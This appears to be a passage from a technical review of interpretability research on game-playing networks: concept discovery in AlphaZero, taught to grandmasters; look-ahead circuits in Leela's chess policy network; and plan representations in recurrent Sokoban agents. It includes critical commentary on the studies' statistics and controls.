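The study also found that the probe was most accurate at one layer and the edit had the most effect at another, both in this network and in a 9-million-parameter version. The same mismatch appears with board edits, so it isn't strong evidence against the pin direction.

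### Searching for concepts without labels

All of these tests start from concepts that people already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that strong human players lack in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). A journal published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

Their method compares lines of play from AlphaZero's search. From a given position, the search produces a preferred line and others that it explored and rejected. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains the preference, and that the concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in the activations of some layer. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations for the position at depth $t$ of the preferred line. Let $z_{t,j}^-$ be those at the same depth of a rejected line that branches off at step $j$. The method then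 solves

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}.$$

Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, makes $v$ sparse, as in McGrath and colleagues' probes. The lines are 5 or 10 moves deep, and $\tilde{T}$ limits how late a rejected line may branch off. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. As written, a vector of zeros satisfies every condition and has the smallest possible norm, so a working version needs another requirement, such as a minimum gap between the two sides.

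To favour advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's own games where the final network and an earlier version, 75 Elo points weaker, preferred different moves. They focused on the last layer of the network's main body and one layer in the part that produces the policy.

A vector that satisfies the conditions almost always exists and is easy to find, because a single position provides at most a few dozen conditions and the vector has 16,384 adjustable numbers, one for each activation in the layer. However, the vector may not describe anything beyond that position.

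Schut and colleagues first checked the method on known concepts, using labelled examples. In the last layer of the network's main body, the conditions held for 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of a piece, 92% when it was a strategic theme from a published test suite, and 76% when it was a term in Stockfish's evaluation. A random direction would satisfy the conditions for about half of the examples.

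They also amplified the strategic themes during a run, replacing the activations $z$ with

$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the change. AlphaZero's policy could then solve more puzzles on the amplified theme, and the gain was larger for vectors that had done better on new examples. This test scores the chosen move, which avoids one of the problems in the pin study. But the comparison was with the unedited network, without a placebo direction. The formula also shrinks the original activations, and with the best setting, $\beta = 0.01$, the added vector is very small unless $\alpha$ is close to 1. Amplifying the wrong theme by the same amount would show how much of the improvement depends on the concept.

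### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Schut and colleagues required that a concept be useful to another network. For each candidate vector, they collected "prototypes", positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. As the student, they used the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the final network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes to match the final network's policy and tested it on the rest.

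They compared this student with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This matters because a vector could encode only "the player to move is doing well". Such a vector would separate good lines from bad ones almost everywhere, but its prototypes would be ordinary positions, and the student should learn no more from them than from a random selection.

Students trained on prototypes learned faster. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. In the examples shown, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions, so part of the benefit was general, perhaps because the prototypes are more instructive.

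The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and as many from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted a set of basis directions from each group of activations. If $u_i^h$ are the directions from human games and $u_i^a$ those from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2.$$

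A positive score means that $k$ directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better than $k$ directions from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

There is some evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. In the last layer of the network's main body, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for human games, although the human positions spanned slightly more dimensions in the input. But the filter is a weak test of whether people know a concept, because grandmasters may understand ideas that rarely come up in their games. The candidate vectors also come from AlphaZero's games, which may bias the test in favour of AlphaZero's directions. Running the same search on positions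 from human games would show how many of the vectors found there also count as "novel".

### Teaching four grandmasters

The last test was whether people could learn the concepts. The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each worked on three or four concepts, which varied by player, and was given four puzzles per concept in each round.

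In the first phase, the grandmasters had two hours to find the best move in each position. In the second, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reasoning. The published scores are anonymous.

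| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and describes this as statistically significant.

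That standard error seems too small. The gains and losses are whole numbers of puzzles that add up to 11. Even if they were spread as evenly as possible, the standard error across the 13 concepts would be about 0.32. That would put the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with seven from the published figure. An improvement of that size is still unlikely to be luck, but with only four puzzles before and four after, a few easy ones could change a concept's result.

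Even a reliable improvement would not show that the players had learned these particular concepts. During the second phase they saw a dozen or more of AlphaZero's answers and could have learned what kinds of moves it tends to play. In one drawn endgame, for example, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that this was the worst choice in practice, because many other moves also drew while giving the opponent chances to go wrong. A player who notices that AlphaZero doesn't favor moves that create such chances can match more of its moves without understanding any new concept.

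Schut and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that the lessons may have primed the players to look for more complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They reply that top players already search for non-obvious ideas routinely and are arguably less susceptible to this, but that the extent of the effect is unclear. The reply is only partly convincing, because the players' answers were judged against AlphaZero's moves, and players of any strength can benefit from learning what kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to play.

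The grandmasters had no control comparable to the student networks' training on random positions. A control group could have separated these explanations. Some players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions for one set of concepts and then solved puzzles on another. Because so few grandmasters were available, each could also have served as their own control by studying half of their concepts and being tested on all of them.

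The scoring may have underrated the players, because in the third phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. Theirs does show that very strong players can follow AlphaZero's plans and, after a short lesson, predict its moves better in unfamiliar positions.

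It is hard to tell what the players learned from the concepts. In a puzzle for one concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster played the bishop to e3 at once. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is then better if the pawn is on h6, which exposes Black's king, but lost if the pawn has not moved. In another puzzle for the same concept, White improves the queen's position to prepare a pawn advance in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

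Strong players already know how to provoke a weakness, and Schut and colleagues say the novelty is in how the known ideas combine. They concede that it may not be immediately clear what these puzzles have in common. To help describe the concept, they built a graph connecting it to known ones, and found links with space and with recapturing pieces. But the graph contains 29% of all possible links among 791 concepts, or more than 200 per concept on average, so a single link reveals little about the concept. The amplification test used only the labelled themes, so it is unknown whether strengthening one of the new vectors would make AlphaZero more likely to choose the corresponding plan.

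## Representations of future moves

Schut and colleagues took their lines of play from AlphaZero's search. Without a search, a network has to choose its move in one pass through its layers. It might recognise features of the current position, such as a fork or an exposed king. It might also use look-ahead, which means computing on moves that would follow the one it chooses. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead in Leela's policy network.

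Each token in Leela represents a square, and the score of a move depends only on the final vectors of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Because of this, Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela also stores information about later moves in the vectors of the squares those moves involve.

In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The rook move is the third move, counting each player's moves separately. If Leela uses look-ahead, the vector for h4 should contain information about the rook move, and changing that information should affect whether Leela moves the knight to g6.

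### Selecting puzzles and altered positions

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. To remove puzzles that simple rules of thumb can solve, they discarded those where a much smaller network (390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million) gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line. They kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, since it is unlikely to represent a line it does not find. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

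Activation patching also needs a second position for each puzzle. If the two positions differ too much, most of their activations will too, and patching them reveals little about look-ahead. A program therefore generated a few hundred variants of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that cut the right move's probability to below 10% in Leela but hardly affected its probability in the small network. It then chose the one that changed the small network's predictions least.

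In the example, the altered square is h6, which is on the same file as h4, so a piece on h6 could block the rook's check. The small network mostly misses the alteration because it matters only through its effect two moves later.

### Patching one square at a time

During a run on the original puzzle, Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for one square after one layer with those from the altered position. The later layers then continued as usual. They repeated this for every square and layer, and measured the change in the log odds of the right move. If the move has probability $p$, its log odds are

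$$L = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, patching the first move's landing square had the largest effect because Leela computes the move's score from it. In the middle layers, patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, lowering the log odds by 1.88 on average at layer 10.

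A drop of 1.88 divides the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1.88}$, or about 6.6. A move with a probability of 50% has odds of 1, so it ends up with odds of 0.15 and a probability of 13%. A move that starts at 90% falls to 58%.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle and averaged these maximums. The result at layer 10 was 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because the square with the largest effect can differ from puzzle to puzzle.

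The second move's landing square had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the best reply from the network does not make the first move look worse.

### Heads that connect the third move to the first

Information on h4 can affect the knight move only if an attention head carries it to one of that move's squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 heads in turn, and head L12H12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect.

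An attention head in Leela has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in head L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting only this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting all 4,095 other weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

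Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square, except back to the square the rook would come from. They used puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, so that the move still had consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

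This result is hard to explain from the current position alone. The rook has not yet reached its landing square, so the lines it would control from there matter only if the network takes that possible move into account.

### Reading the third move from the activations

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. An attention head scores pairs of squares, and the probe does the same. Let $h_y$ be the vector for square $y$ and $t_1$ the landing square of the first move, which the researchers take from Leela's output. Leaving out a constant, the probability that the third move lands on $y$ is

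$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big((U h_y)^{\top} (V h_{t_1})\big),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are learned tables that shorten each vector from 768 numbers to 32. The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in each of the two vectors separately.

After layer 12, the probe predicted the correct square for the third move in 92% of the test puzzles. On an untrained copy of Leela, it reached 15%, compared with less than 2% for choosing one of the 64 squares at random. The board layout therefore provides some information about the third move, but most of the accuracy depends on what Leela has learned.

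The 92% figure applies only to puzzles with one best line that Leela finds. In an ordinary position, several replies may be reasonable, so there may be no definite third move to predict.

### How far the evidence reaches

The puzzles make up 2.5% of the original set, and Jenner and colleagues selected them because they were likely to require look-ahead. They chose the thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles and did not adjust them to the patching or probing results, so the selection does not guarantee those results. Given this selection, the results are weak evidence of how often Leela uses look-ahead in normal play, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that they hold for every position.

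The selection also favoured puzzles whose first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. These made up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. When Jenner and colleagues analysed the remaining 17% separately, most effects pointed in the same direction but were much weaker. The exception was L12H12, where removing the other 4,095 weights had more effect than removing the one between the third and first moves. The head's role in look-ahead is therefore well supported only for puzzles whose first two moves share a square.

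The experiments show that Leela's choice of move depends on information about a specific later move, which is look-ahead in a weak sense. The results are also consistent with pattern recognition, in which Leela would not compute the later positions one after another as a conventional chess program does. For example, a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook is a familiar mating pattern, and a network could learn to connect the two squares without computing the position after the capture. Jenner and colleagues do not have a description of Leela's algorithm precise enough to settle the question.

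Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. They use the word "search" only for such a comparison.

### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to lines of five and seven moves and grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Each set's name has one digit per move, with squares numbered in the order they first appear. The knight sacrifice above belongs to the set 112 because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In the set 123, all three moves land on different squares.

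L12H12 mattered most in set 112, where patching it lowered the log odds by 0.73 on average. No single head had a strong effect in sets 122 and 123. Averaging over all puzzles had therefore hidden large differences between tactics. L12H12 was also more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, was more important in the others.

For five-move lines, the effect of patching the fifth move's landing square depended on the two moves before it:

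| Set | What happens in the last three moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures where the player just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The opponent moves to a square, and the player captures there | Barely visible |

In three-move puzzles, the effect of patching the third move's square followed the same order. In some five-move sets, L12H12 carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. Cruz concludes that Leela applies the same mechanisms at different distances rather than learning a separate rule for each distance. The order is consistent across several sets, but a few of these, such as 12334, do not fit the proposed role of L12H12.

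Cruz also reports that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting the player's next four moves and the three replies in between. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, and much weaker than the evidence for the fifth. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and the probe for that move was only slightly more accurate than one on an untrained network. Cruz describes the seventh move as near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

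Probes could also find the opponent's moves, even though patching the squares of those moves had little effect. The opponent's reply on the fourth move was harder to decode than Leela's own move on the fifth. Leela may encode replies less directly than its own moves, or it may encode them without using them much.

### Two candidate lines

To study alternative lines of play, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each move had to lead to its own clear continuation, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met these conditions.

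Patching the third move's square in line B often made Leela more likely to choose move A, and vice versa. Cruz interprets this as evidence that Leela considers more than one line.

The result does suggest that both lines have look-ahead information behind them. It does not require any comparison between them inside the network. Suppose only two moves have a serious chance, with scores $a$ and $b$ before the softmax. The log odds of A are then

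$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = a - b.$$

If patching a square in line B lowers $b$ by 1, the probability of A rises from 50% to 73% even if A's score stays the same, because the softmax at the last step computes each move's probability from the scores of all the moves. To show that the lines interact earlier, an experiment would have to measure whether A's score changes.

In these puzzles, L12H12 seemed to process the two lines independently. Cruz saw some exchange of information between lines in a few hand-made positions with two different checkmates, but these positions are too few to support a general conclusion. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

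### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

Look-ahead can be present without determining the move Leela plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines this by applying Leela's output step after each layer, much as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. Leela rescales its running vector in every layer, so the researchers kept those rescaling steps and removed only what the later layers would have added.

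The moves read from early layers are weak but not random. In a tournament between these versions of Leela, the one using only the input reached 351 Elo. Counting the first layer as layer 0, strength rose to 993 after layer 5 but only to 1082 after layer 10. It then reached 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. Strength starts to rise steeply at layer 12, where L12H12 carries information from the third move's square to the first's, but the largest gain comes in the last layer. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that look-ahead produces the improvement.

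In some puzzles, the right move is Leela's top choice after a middle layer but not at the final output. The researchers call these "forgotten" puzzles. Using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the full network solves. They also required Leela to find the rest of the line once the first move was played.

A puzzle might fall into the forgotten group by luck, because some middle layers favour checks and captures, and the right move is often one of these. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect, though smaller than before. The probe found that square in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, removing the single weight in L12H12 had a larger effect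 than removing all the head's other weights.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads, so the final MLP must have displaced it. The forgotten moves are mostly aggressive. About 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move. In 97% of cases, Leela's value output rates the position after the right move higher than the one after the move its policy prefers.

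### Preferences for safe moves

The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safety, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. To measure such a preference, they used Stockfish's terms for king safety and threats. If $c(s)$ is the value of a term in position $s$, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi(m)$ is the probability of that move, the network's preference for the term is

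$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big).$$

A positive value means the moves the network favours tend to increase the term. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then calculated which change in the activations would most affect each preference, and shifted the activations in that direction. The best result came from a shift at layer 13 that made Leela give less priority to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela then solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. The same shift recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

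The paper presents this as causal evidence that preferences for safety override solutions found by look-ahead. The edit reverses many of the failures, but it does more than restore solutions that had been overridden. On the general set, Leela with the edit also solved 34.4% of the puzzles whose solution had not ranked first after any layer. Most forgotten puzzles reward a sacrifice, so almost any push towards aggressive play might help with them. Positions where a tempting sacrifice fails would be a useful control, because Leela should still reject those sacrifices if the edit restores the results of look-ahead.

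Leela's policy learns to match the results of a search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so the training target is not the cause of the failures. Such positions may be so rare in training that a general preference for safety was never corrected for them.

### Separate features for rival moves

The earlier studies examined selected squares and heads. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the whole computation in BT4, a larger Leela network. (This is not the Lin who studied Othello-GPT's heuristics.) They replaced each MLP with a transcoder, and each attention layer with a similar sparse model in which every feature carries a single number between squares. The replacements reproduced more than 60% of the variation in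 the original outputs, so they leave out part of the computation.

For a given move, the researchers removed one active feature at a time and recorded how much the move's probability changed. They then compared the 100 most influential features for the network's top two moves. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two sets, their overlap is

$$O = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}.$$

The last column of the table converts each average overlap into an approximate number of shared features.

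| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| One move clearly preferred | 1.63% | 3 |
| Two moves about equally likely | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | 0.3 |

Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The term means that different candidate moves depend on largely separate features, not that the network follows several long lines at once. Some of the separation follows from the design of Leela's output. Leela computes a move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends, and Lin and colleagues found that the influential features gather on those squares in the later layers. Two moves that use different squares would then share few late features, whatever the network computes.

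The 1.63% for clear decisions is also hard to interpret. In those positions the second move has a probability of at most 10%, so removing a feature can change it only slightly, and the list of its most influential features may contain a lot of noise. For this reason, Lin and colleagues mostly chose moves with a probability above 25% for their case studies.

One case study involves look-ahead and has the same key moves as Jenner and colleagues' example, a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook mate on h4. Features for a rook attack are active on h4 while the network is choosing the knight move, and other features carry this information back to g6. These findings agree with the earlier patching results and add detail about what the vector for h4 contains, but only for a single position.

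Another case resembles the forgotten puzzles. White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture at 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed an early feature that marks White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn itself from the board raised it to 91.7%. The pawn plays no part in the checkmate, but Lin and colleagues think its presence makes the network overvalue a secure defence. They base this explanation on a chain of feature labels in one position.

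### Plans on a Sokoban board

In chess, a player's future moves depend on the opponent's replies, so researchers have to select puzzles where the reply is predictable. Sokoban has no opponent. The player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained on levels with an 8×8 playing area, four boxes and four targets. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its actions do. It is recurrent, with three convolutional layers that run three times before each action. In each layer, the hidden state has a vector of 32 numbers for every square.

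Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square:

- from which direction the player will next step onto it, if at all
- in which direction the player will next push a box off it, if at all

Each probe chooses among up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers come from what the network does in the rest of the level, so the probes test for the network's own future behaviour, which may differ from the best solution.

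A probe that received only the vector for the square in question was far more accurate than one that received the raw board. Adding the vectors for the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network stores this information about each square in that square's own vector. The predictions, when drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though part of a route is sometimes missing.

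### Editing the encoded plan

To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" on squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction on the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random vectors of similar length for comparison.

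| Layer edited | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit added a direction only at the first square of the long route, so the network had to produce the rest. After an edit, the probes often showed a new route across the board, which suggests that the edit changed the plan and not just the next action. But these levels offered only two routes, and blocking one makes the other an easy choice. The results for random vectors also varied widely between sets, so some must have worked quite often.

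Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a network of the same design. They used difficult levels from a standard collection and tried to change single steps of the plan. If $p$ is a probe's direction and $h$ the vector for a square, their edit was

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

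This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score to the target $\alpha$. It leaves $h$ unchanged if the score is already at least $\alpha$.

Edits to the direction of a box changed the network's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failures occurred when the new direction would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5% under a more lenient test, which excluded such obvious traps and counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

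Edits to the player's direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, far less often than in Bush and colleagues' levels. The two figures measure different things, because Bush and colleagues edited several squares over many steps and scored the whole route. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the plan driving the network's behaviour consists mainly of box movements. The player's walk between pushes may follow from these movements.

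When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan. Othello-GPT similarly restored a flipped disc to its original state in the next layer. In both cases the researchers had changed only part of the network's information, and the rest still described the original situation.

### How the plans grow

The probe for box directions predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. That is ten times the number of moves in Leela's look-ahead, but the two are not directly comparable because many of the 50 steps are spent walking or pushing a box in a straight line, and no opponent interferes. Taufeeque and colleagues also left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

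Bush and colleagues tracked how the plans formed by applying their probes after each internal run of the layers. Some routes grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow at the same time. The design suits this growth because a convolution combines each square with its neighbours, so a route can extend to the square beside its end. With three layers and three runs per action, a route could in principle grow by nine squares between actions through convolutions alone.

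Sometimes the network replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one, or reassigned a box to another target. Bush and colleagues say the whole process resembles a parallel search from both ends. They base this description on a set of examples and did not derive the procedure from the network's weights.

The plans also improve with time. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before acting, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues report that waiting six extra steps at the start raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. Without those steps, the network tended to push its first box too early in levels where doing so blocks the solution.

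The trained network also creates such delays by walking in circles before a push it cannot undo. The plan read by the probes changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues penalized waiting less than moving during training, the network replaced some of the circling with standing still, as expected if the circling serves to gain time.

The encoded plan is detailed enough to choose moves from. The last part of the network, which turns the hidden state into an action, works only on levels of the size used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with probes, which let them run the same convolutional layers on larger boards, including a 13×17 level that the network solved.

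The two teams disagree about whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues count the fact that the network replaces blocked routes as evidence that it evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as producing several plans, estimating the value of each and picking the best. They found no probe that could read such values, and the benefit of extra time did not correlate with the number of positions that a standard search algorithm examines. They have low confidence in their conclusion that the network does not search, since it might evaluate plans in a way their probes missed. Both sets of results fit a network that keeps one main plan and repairs it as problems appear, which would not need to compare finished alternatives.
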